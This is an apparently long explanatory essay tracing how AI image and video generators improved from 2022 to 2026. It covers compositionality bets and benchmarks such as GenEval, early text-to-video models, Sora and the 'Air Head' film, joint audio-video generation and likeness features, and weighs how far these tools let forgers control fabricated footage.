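Forecasters were too optimistic about 2023. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) shows a community forecast of 90% for a win by the end of that year, as judged by Surge AI's Edwin Chen. Chen accepted only two of the five prompts, the cat and the farmer. A year later, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, credited Imagen 3 with four of the five, one more than Alexander allowed.

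The final result was clearer. Alexander reports in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that ChatGPT 4o drew all five scenes correctly on the first try, and Gwern agreed that he had won. OpenAI had built this image generator into a language model, which predicts a picture piece by piece as the first DALL-E did. That fits Alexander's guess that better handling of language would solve the problem, and is evidence against the view that the solution had to come from something beyond language models.

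Marcus, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, conceded the bet but not the larger point. He argued that the five prompts had been public for three years, so they could have entered the training data, and that a company can train a model to fix any known failure. He tried a new prompt with five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. ChatGPT 4o failed four times in a row. Marcus predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. Alexander had also found a prompt that the model failed, which combined a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven holding a key. He suggested that the model was running out of something like working memory.

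Both men's evidence is consistent with steady progress on longer and longer descriptions. By April 2026, ChatGPT Images 2.0 had produced a picture of a horse riding an astronaut, who rides a pelican on a bicycle while a police car chases them. Willison (2026), a software developer who tests each new model with a pelican on a bicycle, posted the picture. The model also added a road sign that nobody had requested, reading "WHY ARE YOU LIKE THIS". A single picture of a famous example cannot show how often the model gets such scenes right. Measuring that takes a test with many prompts.

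### What the benchmarks measure

GenEval, a test by Ghosh and colleagues, has 553 short prompts in six groups: one object, two objects, a given number of objects, colour, relative position, and two objects, each in a different colour. A typical prompt asks for a photo of a purple dog and a black chair. The model makes four pictures for each prompt. An object detector, a program that finds and outlines things in a picture, checks that the right objects are there, counts them and compares their positions. CLIP then identifies the colour of each object. A picture counts as correct only if everything matches the prompt.

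Ghosh and colleagues compared the automatic verdicts with those of human judges on 1,200 pictures and found 83% agreement, compared with 88% between two humans. The 2023 scores supported Marcus's description of the problem. Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 0.43 overall, and the best model, IF-XL, scored 0.61. Nearly every model could draw a single object, but none got more than 15% of positions right. IF-XL led on the two-colour prompts with 35%, and Stable Diffusion 2.1 tended to swap the two colours. Longer training barely helped the first version of Stable Diffusion, but the second version, which had a different text network, did significantly better.

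Scores later rose to about 0.9, and *RAISE* (2026), a method that repeatedly checks and improves a picture, reached 0.94. By then, some of the remaining failures were errors in the test itself. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 23,000 human judgements for *GenEval 2* and found that the automatic scorer gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, a Google model also known as Nano Banana, 75.4%, while people gave it 93.1%. The human score was 96.7% when a language model expanded the prompts first. Its object detector had been trained on older photos, and the scorer's rules could reject a correct picture of a suitcase under a table because the two outlines overlapped. In *EPIC* (2026), the language model GPT-5.5 rechecked pictures that GenEval had failed and reached a different verdict on some in every category, including colour, counting and position.

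People can now assume that a leading model will draw a red block on a blue one. Kamath and colleagues wrote a harder test of 800 prompts, each with three to ten details to get right, such as "a green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo". Human judges found that the best model got 85.3% of the details right but only 35.8% of whole prompts. One wrong detail fails the whole prompt, so if each detail came out right 85% of the time, independently of the rest, a prompt with ten details would succeed about one time in five. The leading models did worse than that on the most complicated prompts, scoring close to zero. They struggled most with counting, positions and verbs such as "chasing".

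Models have improved a good deal since, although the newer scores come from an automatic measure that is more lenient than the human one. A vision model estimates the probability that each detail in the picture is right, and the score is the geometric mean of those probabilities. Three details with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give a score of 0.43, where a strict judge would probably fail the picture. Nano Banana scores 44.6 out of 100 on this measure, against 31.0 from human judges. *Look Back to Move Forward* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports 63.4 for Nano Banana's successor, Nano Banana 2, and *GenDAG* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 81.0 for OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. This is a large improvement, but a score of 81 does not mean that 81% of the pictures are right.

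Software can also do the checking that users once did themselves. Bai and colleagues built an agent, a language model that plans the picture, inspects the result and tries again. Using it with the open-weight model Qwen-Image-2.1 raised the score from 15.0 to 79.5 without any change to the image model. Wang and colleagues' agent, which can also return to an earlier attempt when an edit makes things worse, reached 84.3 with a related model. These systems still discard many attempts, but the user does not have to look at them.

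*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) tests image models on 801 deliberately difficult prompts, such as a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun, or 23 dice that add up to 131. The best image model, Nano Banana Pro, fully satisfied 23.9% of the prompts that the automatic judge could score. The score therefore reveals little about ordinary requests, and few fabrications need details like an exact dice total. It does support Marcus's prediction so far, since anyone who looks for failures can still find them easily.

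The results also suggest that part of the difficulty is about language, especially for prompts about written text. When GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, rewrote the prompts for GPT-Image-2.5, the share of prompts fully satisfied rose from 14.9% to 33.0%. The share rose from 30.4% to 62.2% on prompts about written text, but fell from 18.4% to 12.5% on spatial prompts. GPT-6 Astra, which drew its pictures by writing computer code, fully satisfied 40.5% of prompts. Code can place objects exactly, but Astra's pictures scored lower for visual quality, which matters to a forger who needs them to look like photographs.

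## 2022 to 2024: from still images to silent video

Although a video is a series of still pictures, models that could generate detailed video came about a year and a half after photorealistic image generation reached home computers. Stable Diffusion let people make photorealistic pictures from a prompt on their own computers in August 2022. OpenAI previewed Sora, which could generate up to a minute of detailed video of almost any scene, in February 2024. Most people could not use Sora until that December, and its clips had no sound.

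### Why video is harder than stills

An image model asked sixteen times for a dog running on a beach will produce sixteen dogs on sixteen beaches. In a video, every frame has to show the same dog, with the same markings and the shadow on the same side, and if the dog runs behind a rock, the same dog has to come out. Viewers immediately notice small disagreements between frames, such as flicker or a jacket that changes colour. *Make-A-Video* (Singer, Polyak and colleagues, 2022) explains that if a team adds video layers to an image model without training them, the network generates a set of different pictures, each faithful to the prompt but with no continuity between them.

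Video models also had less training data than image models. Villegas, Moraldo and colleagues (2022) note in *Phenaki* that billions of captioned pictures were available at the time, while WebVid, a widely used collection of captioned videos, had about 10 million. They add that one short prompt can fully describe only a very short video, because so much changes in a longer one.

Then there is the computing. A clip of 5.3 seconds at 1280 by 768 pixels and 24 frames a second contains about 126 million pixels, 480 times as many as one of Stable Diffusion's pictures. A network keeps the frames consistent by comparing patches of the video with one another, an operation called attention. For $m$ frames of $N$ patches each, comparing every patch with every other takes $(mN)^2$ comparisons. With 16 frames of 1,024 patches, that is about 268 million. Most of the early systems split the work. They compared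 each patch with the others in its own frame, and then with the patches in the same position in the other frames, which takes

$$mN^2 + Nm^2$$

comparisons, or about 17 million in this example. The drawback is that a moving object does not stay in the same position, so the network can follow it only indirectly.

### Three early text-to-video models

In April 2022, *Video Diffusion Models* reported "promising first results" in using diffusion to generate video clips from text. Three larger systems followed that autumn, one from Meta and two from Google.

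Captioned video was scarce, so Meta's Make-A-Video was trained without it. Singer and colleagues reasoned that a model could learn what things look like and what people call them from captioned pictures, and how they move from uncaptioned footage. They trained an image model on 2.3 billion captioned pictures. One of its networks turns a prompt into the list of numbers that CLIP would give to a matching picture, and another draws a picture from that list. Because only the first network handles words, the team could add layers for time to the drawing network and train them on 10 million clips without captions.

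Make-A-Video first generates 16 frames of 64 by 64 pixels. Another network fills in four frames between each neighbouring pair, which gives 76 frames, or about three seconds at 24 frames a second. Two more networks enlarge the frames to 768 by 768. Enlarging a picture means inventing detail, and if each frame gets different details, the video flickers. The first enlarging network therefore works on several frames together. Doing the same in the second would have taken too much memory, so it starts every frame from the same noise to encourage matching details.

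Judges compared clips from Make-A-Video and CogVideo, a public text-to-video model, on 300 prompts that Singer and colleagues had collected from paid workers. They preferred Make-A-Video's clips 77% of the time for quality and 71% for how well they matched the prompt. CogVideo was a weak rival, so these results do not show that the clips were realistic. The method also limited control over motion, because the model learned what words mean from still images. A photo of someone waving looks much the same whether the hand is moving left to right or right to left, so the model could not learn the difference.

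*Imagen Video* (Ho, Chan and colleagues, 2022) used a chain of seven diffusion models. The first produces 16 frames of 40 by 24 pixels, at three frames a second. Of the other six, some add frames between the existing ones and others enlarge the picture, until there are 128 frames of 1280 by 768. The first model sets who is in the scene and roughly what happens using 15,360 pixels. The final clip has 8,192 times as many, so the enlarging models, which also receive the prompt, add almost all of the fine detail.

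Imagen Video trained on 14 million captioned clips and hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, which it treated as videos one frame long. It could then animate scenes in styles that rarely appear in real footage, such as a cat eating in the style of a Van Gogh painting. Ho and colleagues found that the first model in the chain kept improving as they enlarged it from 500 million to 5.6 billion parameters. Google's researchers had seen little benefit from enlarging the diffusion part of their image model, so Ho and colleagues concluded that video was the harder task and that even larger models would do better.

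Phenaki, also from Google, was designed to make longer videos. Like the first DALL-E, it compresses its material into codes and uses a transformer, rather than diffusion, to predict them from the prompt. Unlike DALL-E, it starts with all the codes hidden and fills them in over 12 to 48 rounds. Its training clips lasted 1.4 seconds, at eight frames a second and 128 by 128 pixels. To make a longer video, the software gives the model the last few frames it generated, typically five, and the model continues from there. The user can change the prompt along the way, so the video can follow a story written as a list of prompts, and it can last for minutes.

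Five frames cover about 0.6 seconds, so the model has no record of anything that left the picture before then. When the prompt changes, the model transforms what is already in the picture. In one example, a teddy bear swimming under water gradually turns into a panda when the prompt calls for one. Villegas and colleagues did not think the videos could generally pass for real, but they wrote that reaching this standard for selected examples was "within the realm of possibility, even today".

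Google released neither of its models. Ho and colleagues gave biased and explicit training data as their reason, and Villegas and colleagues added the risk of fake videos of real people. Meta did not release Make-A-Video either. But other researchers soon found that they could start from a public image model. *Align Your Latents* (Blattmann 2023) describes turning Stable Diffusion into a text-to-video model by training only the added time layers, which needed relatively few captioned videos. The trained layers also worked in customised copies of Stable Diffusion, so a user who had trained a copy to depict a particular person or pet could put that subject in a video. In June 2023 the New York company Runway opened Gen-2 to the public. It made clips of a few seconds from a prompt.

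### Editing existing footage with a prompt

Until late 2022, nobody could change a real video much by describing the edit in words. Running an image editor on each frame makes the video flicker, because the editor handles each frame independently. Three methods published between December 2022 and February 2023 did better, each using different information from the original footage.

In *Tune-A-Video*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2022) started with Stable Diffusion and a single captioned clip, such as a man skiing. They added time layers and had the network compare each frame with the first frame and the one before it, which takes far less computation than comparing it with all the others. They trained parts of the network on that one clip, which took about ten minutes on a data-centre graphics card. To keep the original movement, the software runs the generation process backwards on the clip to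 find the noise that would have produced it. It then generates a new video from that noise with an edited prompt, so the skier can become Spider Man, or the snow a beach.

The edited video keeps the motion and rough layout of the original. The prompt can change the subject, setting and style, and can add a hat or remove a watermelon. The method went wrong when several objects overlapped in the original. In one result, two pandas merged into one mass. Wu and colleagues suspected that the problem came from the underlying image model, which already had trouble with scenes of several objects.

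*Structure and Content-Guided Video Synthesis with Diffusion Models* (Esser, Chiu and colleagues, 2023) describes Runway's Gen-1, which edits a user's clip in about a minute without first being trained on it. Gen-1 keeps a depth map of each frame, which estimates how far each part of the scene is from the camera. The map records where the people and furniture are, while their colours and textures come from the prompt or an example picture. In training, the model learned to rebuild clips from their depth maps and CLIP's numbers for one frame of each, so it needed no captions. Users can also blur the depth maps, which lets the prompt change the scene more.

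Esser and colleagues extended guidance to deal with flicker. In ordinary guidance the software compares predictions with and without the prompt. Gen-1 also compares predictions made frame by frame with predictions made for the frames together:

$$\hat{\mu} = \mu_{\text{frame}} + \omega_t\,(\mu_{\text{video}} - \mu_{\text{frame}}) + \omega\,(\mu_{\text{video},c} - \mu_{\text{video}})$$

Here $\mu_{\text{frame}}$ is the prediction that treats each frame as a separate picture, $\mu_{\text{video}}$ is the prediction for the whole clip, and $\mu_{\text{video},c}$ also uses the content the user asked for. The setting $\omega$ is the familiar one, and $\omega_t$ is new. Raising $\omega_t$ from 0.5 to 1.5 made the video smoother, increasing the average similarity between neighbouring frames from 0.924 to 0.972, but reduced the match with the prompt from 0.282 to 0.275, so the user has to trade one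 against the other.

In a test on 35 prompts, judges preferred Gen-1 to each of the rival methods between 74% and 91% of the time. They were asked which video fitted the description better, so the result is weak evidence of realism. Gen-1's main failing comes from the depth map, which still contains the outline of everything in the scene. Gen-1 can turn a hiker into an alien of about the same build, but it cannot make an edit that needs a very different shape.

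Neither method is good at changing what happens. *Dreamix* (Molad, Horwitz and colleagues, 2023) uses Imagen Video to edit motion as well. It shrinks the original video to 16 frames of 40 by 24 pixels and adds noise, which leaves only a blurry impression of the scene. Imagen Video's chain of models then rebuilds a sharp video that fits both that impression and the prompt. The method turned a monkey eating into a bear dancing, and made a puppy leap.

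A smudge does not contain a particular dog's face, so the team first trained the model on the original clip. Training on the clip alone taught it the old movement so thoroughly that it had trouble producing the new one. The team therefore also trained it on the clip's frames in no order, which taught it how the dog looked but not how it moved. The training took about 30 minutes per video on large machines.

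Ten people rated edits of 29 YouTube videos from 1 to 5 for quality, fidelity to the original and match with the prompt. Molad and colleagues counted an edit as a success if it averaged more than 2 on each. Dreamix succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 15% for frame-by-frame editing and 40% for Imagen Video working from the prompt alone. That threshold is low, and Dreamix averaged only 3.1 for quality. The best amount of noise also varied from one prompt to the next, so a user would have needed several attempts to find it.

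### Sora

OpenAI previewed Sora on 15 February 2024, 21 months after Millière's preprint. The table compares it with the models of 2022.

| Model | Shown | Longest clip | Largest frame (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make-A-Video | September 2022 | 76 frames (about 3 seconds) | 768 × 768 |
| Imagen Video | October 2022 | 5.3 seconds | 1280 × 768 |
| Phenaki | October 2022 | minutes | 128 × 128 |
| Sora, preview | February 2024 | 1 minute | 1920 × 1080 |
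| Sora, on sale | December 2024 | 20 seconds | 1920 × 1080 |

OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) explains the general method but omits the model's size, its training data and most of the engineering. An autoencoder first compresses a video in width, height and time. The software then cuts the compressed video into space-time patches, each covering a small area for a short time. These patches do the job that pieces of words do in a language model. A diffusion transformer receives noisy patches and the prompt, and predicts the clean patches. Because the patches can fill a grid of any shape, one model can make stills as well as widescreen and vertical videos of different lengths. Earlier teams usually cropped their training videos to a standard size. OpenAI found that a version of Sora trained on square crops sometimes left the subject partly out of the frame.

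OpenAI also dealt with the lack of good captions. It trained a model to write detailed descriptions of videos and used it to caption the entire training set, which improved both the quality of the generated videos and how closely they matched the prompt. Because Sora had learned from long descriptions, it worked best with long prompts, so OpenAI had a language model expand whatever the user typed. This gets better results from short prompts, but it complicates Millière's claim about description, because many of the details in the finished clip come from the language model rather than the user.

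OpenAI compared samples made with the same prompt and starting noise at several points in training. The samples improved markedly with more training computation, and OpenAI credited scale for abilities that nobody had built in. When the camera moved, people and scenery shifted as they would in three dimensions. People and objects often stayed the same after being hidden from view. A painter could leave brush strokes that remained on the canvas. OpenAI picked all of these videos and reported no scores or success rates, but the difference from the clips of 2022 was plain.

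OpenAI listed several failures in the same report:

- Sora got the physics of many simple events wrong, such as glass shattering.
- Someone could eat food without leaving a mark on it.
- Long clips could become incoherent.
- Objects sometimes appeared from nowhere.

Its announcement page added two failures that affect control more directly: confusing left with right and not following a particular camera path. Even the showcase clips had mistakes. *Generated Video Gets Real(er)*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a clip of two pirate ships fighting in a cup. The camera moves until the rim is out of the frame, and then the rim rises out of the waves.

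### LeCun and world models

A few days before the Sora preview, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said at the World Government Summit in Dubai that researchers did not know how to train a system on video the way they train language models on text. When Sora appeared, people shared a clip of his remarks as a prediction that had failed within the week.

LeCun replied on social media that making realistic videos from prompts does not show that a system understands the physical world. Many videos would satisfy any given prompt, and the model has to produce only one of them. Far fewer videos are plausible continuations of one real scene, especially after a specific action. For a prompt about a glass falling off a table, any glass and any table will do, but a household robot needs to predict whether a particular glass will fall if it moves the tray, not what every splinter will look like.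 LeCun therefore favoured systems that predict a simplified summary of what comes next, leaving out details that do not matter for acting.

LeCun's argument is about world models, meaning systems that can predict what will follow from an action, so Sora's realism does not refute it. He doubted exactly the kind of claim OpenAI made in the title of its report, which called video models "world simulators". *Generated Video Gets Real(er)* raised a similar doubt about whether Sora had learned a world model. But LeCun's remark in Dubai was easy to misread as a prediction that good video generation was far off, which proved wrong within days.

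Millière's forecast does not depend on who is right about this, because a forger, unlike a robot, needs only one plausible video. But a model that doesn't simulate physics reliably will sometimes show glass breaking incorrectly, which can reveal that a video is fabricated.

### Making "Air Head"

OpenAI gave a few artists early access to Sora. Shy Kids, a three-person production company in Toronto, used it to make "Air Head", a roughly 90-second film about a man with a yellow balloon for a head. DW's *'Air Head'* reported that at first glance nobody could tell it from live action, and mentioned small adjustments afterwards, such as colour corrections. Patrick Cederberg, who handled the post-production, described more work than that in fxguide's *Actually using SORA* (2024).

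At that stage Sora accepted only text, so the team described the balloon and the man's clothes in great detail in every prompt and hoped that the shots would match. Sometimes the balloon was not yellow, or had a face on it, or had a string hanging down the man's shirt, presumably because balloons in the training data tend to have strings. The team removed the faces and strings by hand and recoloured the balloon. Many clips came out in slow motion although nobody had asked for it, so the team adjusted the speed. They generated everything at a low resolution to save time and enlarged it with other software, then stabilised shots, corrected the colours and added film grain. The song was from their own back catalogue, and Cederberg voiced the character.

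Camera instructions were unreliable too. Cederberg guessed that asking for a pan worked about six times out of ten. For one shot, the team wanted the camera to rise from the man's jeans to the balloon, but Sora kept the balloon in the frame throughout. So they generated the shot in a tall format, then moved a smaller frame up it. Cederberg compared timing an action within a clip to playing a slot machine.

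Reports of the film often repeat that it took 300 seconds of generated video for every second on screen. Cederberg offered the figure as a guess, warning "My math is bad", and it does not fit his memory of "hundreds" of clips, each 10 to 20 seconds long. At 300 to 1, a 90-second film needs 27,000 seconds of video, or 1,350 clips even if each lasted 20 seconds. Two hundred clips of 10 seconds would make the ratio about 22 to 1, and 900 clips of 20 seconds would make it 200 to 1. Each clip took 10 to 20 minutes to generate, so making 1,350 one after another would have taken more than nine days without a break, in a production that lasted two weeks at most.

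Even the lower ratio does not mean that 21 takes out of 22 were bad. The team usually asked for 20 seconds so that they could choose the best few seconds, which would leave most of the material unused even if every take had been good. They also worked like documentary makers, collecting shots and building the story from them. Someone who needed one exact scene would have had less freedom to do that, and would probably have found Sora harder to use than Shy Kids did.

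Still, three people made the film in about two weeks, very quick for an effects film. heise online's *Sora's "Air Head"* notes that OpenAI presented it as made with Sora and did not mention the later work. Viewers who judged the model by the film were therefore also judging Cederberg's repairs.

### On sale

In April 2024, fxguide doubted that OpenAI would soon release Sora in its existing form. The Metaculus question *When will OpenAI publicly release Sora, its text-to-video model?* (2024) opened the same month. Its 15 forecasters gave a median date of 9 February 2025, with the middle half of the forecast between 22 December 2024 and 11 May 2025. They gave a 10% chance of a release after 30 December 2025.

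OpenAI began selling Sora on 9 December 2024, as part of its paid ChatGPT subscriptions. The new version was faster than the one Shy Kids had used and accepted pictures and videos as well as text, but its videos could be no longer than 20 seconds. They were still silent, and OpenAI added sound with Sora 2 in 2025.

If "publicly" means that ordinary people could pay to use the model, the release came two months before the median and 13 days before the middle half of the forecast began. But OpenAI did not open Sora in the European Union and the United Kingdom until the end of February 2025. If a public release has to include those countries, it came almost three weeks after the median. The forecasters were therefore slightly too cautious or slightly too hopeful, depending on the definition, but there were too few of them for either miss to show much about how well people could predict the technology.

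## 2025 and 2026: video with speech, real likenesses and editing by instruction

When OpenAI put Sora on sale in December 2024, its clips were silent, and users had to add any speech afterwards. In May 2025 Google released Veo 3, which generated speech, sound effects and background noise together with the picture, a feature called native audio. A user could write a line of dialogue into the prompt and get a clip of somebody saying it. This helped forgers, since a fake confession is of little use without a voice.

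### Generating picture and sound together

Earlier systems usually worked in sequence, making a silent video and then adding sound, or starting from a recording and making a video to fit it. HaCohen, Brazowski and colleagues (2026) explain in *LTX-2* why neither order works well. Speech determines how the lips move, so a system that makes the video first has to fix the lip movements before the words are chosen. The scene determines how the speech sounds, because a voice echoes in a church and not in a field, so a system that makes the sound first has to fix the echo before the scene exists.

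Google describes Veo 3 as a single diffusion process that produces both picture and sound, but it has not published the details, and OpenAI has published even less about how Sora 2 works. LTX-2, an open-weight model from the software company Lightricks, has a full technical description, so it is a better guide to how the method works.

LTX-2 compresses the picture and the sound separately, using an autoencoder much like Sora's for the picture. It converts the sound into a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each pitch is from moment to moment. A second autoencoder turns the chart into a series of codes, each covering about a twenty-fifth of a second, so a 20-second clip has roughly 500 of them.

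Two transformers then run side by side, one with 14 billion parameters for the picture and one with 5 billion for the sound. Both start from noise and remove it in steps. Each transformer is a stack of blocks, and in every block it does the following:

1. It compares the patches or codes of its own stream with one another.
2. It takes in information from the prompt.
3. It takes in information from the other stream.
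4. It processes the result and passes it to the next block.

The third step keeps the lips in sync with the voice. When the network compares patches of the picture with sound codes, the only position it considers is their position in time. A patch showing the mouth at 3.2 seconds therefore draws mainly on the sound around 3.2 seconds, and that sound draws on the patch.

Suppose the prompt describes a woman saying "baby". People close their lips to make a "b". Early in the process, the sound may contain only a faint burst where the "b" will be, and the picture only a blurry mouth. In the real footage the model trained on, such a burst nearly always came with closed lips, so closing the lips at that moment makes the network's predictions more accurate. If the blurry mouth is already closing slightly later, the burst can move to match. The sound and picture adjust to each other at every step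 until both are clear, so no separate program has to align them at the end.

HaCohen and colleagues looked at which parts of the picture and sound the network connected. In close-ups of someone speaking, the connections centred on the lips. When two people talked in turn, they shifted from one speaker to the other. Captions in the training data transcribed the dialogue and identified the speaker, language and accent, which helped the model learn to produce speech from a written line.

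The user can strengthen the link between the streams through guidance. LTX-2 uses two guidance settings:

$$\hat{M} = M(x,t,m) + s_t\,[M(x,t,m) - M(x,\varnothing,m)] + s_m\,[M(x,t,m) - M(x,t,\varnothing)]$$

Here $M$ is the network's prediction for one stream, $x$ is that stream's noisy latent, $t$ is the prompt and $m$ is the information from the other stream. The symbol $\varnothing$ means that the software has left something out. Suppose that the prediction for one number in the picture is 0.20 with everything included, 0.18 without the prompt and 0.15 without the sound. At settings of 3 and 3, which the team used for the picture, the result is

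$$0.20 + 3 \times 0.02 + 3 \times 0.05 = 0.41$$

In this example the sound changes the number more than the prompt does. Raising $s_m$ improved the timing between the picture and the sound.

Scenes with several speakers are the weak point, and LTX-2 sometimes gave a line to the wrong character. A sound code has a position in time but not in the frame, so when two faces are visible, timing alone cannot determine which mouth should move. *The Attention Triangle in Audio-Video Models* (2026) investigates this kind of error by comparing LTX-2 with a silent version that has almost the same visual network. It traces how information travels from the intended speaker's part of the picture into the sound and then back into the picture, where it can end up in the wrong place.

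Later models have reduced the problem but not removed it. *Seedance 2.0* (2026), a paper by the Seed team at ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, reports how experts rated the match between picture and sound on a scale from 1 to 5. Seedance 2.0 averaged 3.75, compared with 2.91 for its predecessor, 2.65 for Sora 2 Pro and 2.54 for Google's Veo 3.1. On Chinese conversations between several people, it scored 3.86 and its predecessor 2.36. ByteDance designed the test, so the results may favor its own model. It also reported that the model still makes lip-sync errors in scenes with several speakers. A forger can often avoid the problem, because a fake statement needs only one person talking to a camera.

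### Putting a real person in the scene

OpenAI released Sora 2, which generated video with sound, on 30 September 2025, along with a phone app built around a feature called cameos. Users recorded themselves in the app, reading out some numbers and turning their head, so that it could check they were really there and capture their face and voice. A prompt could then put them in any scene, speaking in something close to their own voice. They could let friends or everybody use their cameo, withdraw that permission later and delete any video they appeared in.

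OpenAI also said in its announcement that the model could do the same with any person, animal or object after being shown a video of them. So although the app required consent, the model could have worked just as well from a recording of someone who had never agreed. OpenAI has since shut Sora down, but other companies offer similar tools. Kling AI, a business of the Chinese company Kuaishou, says users of its VIDEO 3.0 Omni model can upload or record a video of a character and attach a voice to it. Makers differ in how strictly they block the faces of real people.

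None of this requires the user to train anything. In 2022, DreamBooth had to train a model further on three to five photos of each new subject. *Kling-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes a single model that converts words, pictures and video into one shared representation and generates from it. In a design of this kind, the user only has to attach a photo to supply a likeness. The photo becomes another set of patches, and the network can compare each part of the new video with them, much as it does with the words of the prompt.

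A written prompt alone can also produce a voice. In Seedance 2.0, the prompt can specify a language, a dialect, singing or an off-screen narrator. As with faces, a description can specify a type of voice but not a particular stranger's, so imitating a neighbour still requires a recording.

### Specifying the camera, the timing and the cuts

Seedance 2.0 came out in China in February 2026. It accepts text, images, video and audio in a single request, and other companies soon allowed more of these inputs per request.

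| Model | Released | Longest clip in one pass | Pictures | Clips | Recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | February 2026 | 15 seconds | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Seedance 2.5 | July 2026 | 30 seconds | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Kling 4.0 | October 2026 | 30 seconds | 10 | 5 | voices count towards a total of 15 inputs |
| MAGI-2 | November 2026 | 30 seconds | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The limits for Seedance 2.5 come from the documentation of Cloudflare, an internet company that offers the model to developers. The limits for Kling 4.0 come from 杨 (2026), *快手可灵 AI Kling 4.0 将于 10 月上线，支持 4K HDR 与 30 秒视频生成*, an article that reprints the maker's own description. The breakdown for MAGI-2, a model from the Chinese start-up Sand.ai, comes from Faisal (2026), *Sand.ai's MAGI-2 Makes 30 Seconds of 1080p Video With Sound*.

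Two other large companies have comparable models. Google presented Gemini Omni Flash at its 2026 I/O conference, according to heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*. Alibaba's Wan 3.0 makes clips of 2 to 30 seconds with sound. On Magnific, a site that sells access to many video models, a typical Wan 3.0 clip lasts only 8 seconds, according to Magnific's *Wan 3*, so most paying users there evidently want short shots.

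The references let the user show what is hard to put into words. The early version of Sora often ignored written requests for camera movements, but a Seedance 2.0 user can attach a clip with the right movement and ask the model to copy the movement but not the scene. Kling 4.0 also accepts storyboards, wireframe drawings, depth-map videos and videos of untextured 3D models, according to 杨 (2026), in *可灵AI新一代模型Kling 4.0正式上线，支持最高10-bit HDR、30秒原生直出*. Magnific has a tool for planning a camera path in a simple 3D space and passing it to Seedance 2.5. These inputs do for video what ControlNet's stick figures and outlines did for still pictures. They also move the work away from description, since somebody has to plan the path or find the clip.

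Users used to have little control over when things happened in a generated video. Kling 4.0 now lets them set up to ten keyframes, pictures that the video must reach at chosen moments. Ten keyframes spread evenly over 30 seconds, including the first and last frames, leave gaps of about 3.3 seconds for the model to fill. Sand.ai's launch page, *MAGI-2* (2026), describes the model as having "precision timeline control". 量子位's *顶尖商用级AI视频每秒只要5毛！中国开源新势力拿下全球第一* (2026) reports that MAGI-2 users can place cuts to the millisecond and supply a script of up to 20,000 characters.

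Kling 4.0 accepts prompts of up to 8,000 tokens (pieces of words), or roughly 6,000 English words. That is 200 words for every second of a 30-second clip, far more than most people would want to write. A user who wants very fine detail is unlikely to run out of space to describe it, although the model may not follow the whole description.

Reviewers' tests give some idea of what a long request produces. 数字生命卡兹克 (2026), in *可灵4.0深夜上线，支持30秒一镜到底，熟悉的可灵回来了*, gave Kling 4.0 a picture of a man and a picture of a city. The prompt asked for thugs to chase the man, for him to knock over a fruit stall and run into the traffic, and for the camera to follow throughout. The blogger was pleased, and noticed that a cardboard box crumpled under the man when he fell on it. A second test used no references, only a long prompt describing a circus in one continuous 30-second shot, with a fast dive through a narrow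 curtain, a flock of pigeons, feathers, gold dust and a sudden change to slow motion. The blogger liked that clip too. It is one of the better examples of Millière's forecast on the strict reading, because every instruction was in words.

智东西's *视频模型黑马杀到全球第一，30秒长镜头一次生成，价格打到Seedance 1/10* (2026) describes a similar test of MAGI-2 before its release. An astronaut had to float across a cabin, watch his daughter on a video call and reach out to touch the screen, in that order. The reporter found that his suit and arm badge stayed the same for the full 30 seconds, as did a red sticker on the girl's forehead and a baby photo clipped beside the screen. Two years earlier, Shy Kids could not keep a balloon yellow from one shot to the next.

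These are single clips that reviewers chose to show. The Kling blogger, who used tens of thousands of credits in one night of testing, still thinks such models will always have some randomness.

The models also fill in much of what the user leaves out. Kling 4.0 expands and polishes the prompt before using it, as Sora did. MAGI-2 can plan the shots, camera moves and action from a short synopsis. Some of that planning seems to happen inside the video model. In a demonstration, Sand.ai switched off the software that rewrites prompts and gave MAGI-2 only an instruction and a picture of an unsolved 9-by-9 sudoku. The video showed the correct numbers appearing one by one. This planning helps someone with a vague idea, but it also means that a good clip is weaker evidence that the user controlled the result.

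### A fight scene from two lines

In February 2026 the Irish filmmaker Ruairi Robinson posted a clip of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt fighting on a rooftop. Neither actor had taken part. Robinson had made it with Seedance 2.0, reportedly from a two-line prompt.

Two lines hold perhaps 30 words, enough to name the two men, put them on a roof and start the fight. Because the men are film stars, their names are sufficient to specify their faces, whereas unknown men would have required photos.

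A prompt of 30 words leaves the model to supply nearly all the details of the scene, including who throws the first punch, how the other man reacts, what they are wearing, what the light is like, when the shot changes, where the camera goes next and what each blow sounds like. At its maximum length of 15 seconds, a Seedance 2.0 clip at 24 frames a second and 1280 by 720 pixels has 360 frames and more than 330 million pixels. ByteDance's paper describes the model as able to plan a sequence of shots on its own, which a scene like this needs.

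Chris Umé's Cruise clips of 2021 took months of specialist work, whereas Robinson needed no footage and no impersonator. But Umé decided exactly what Cruise did in them, because Miles Fisher acted it out and Umé could correct any frame. Robinson got a convincing fight between two particular men, though countless other fights would have fit the same description.

The clip is therefore strong evidence about realism, range and access, but weak evidence about control. To make Pitt duck the second punch and fall against a particular door, a user would have to write a much longer script, draw a storyboard, or film two friends acting out the moves and attach the footage. The last option would require some of the work that Fisher did for Umé, although the friends would not need to look like anyone in particular.

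### Editing real footage by instruction

The 2023 video editing methods, such as Gen-1 and Dreamix, each kept only part of the original video. The models of 2025 and 2026 take the whole clip as a reference, along with an instruction.

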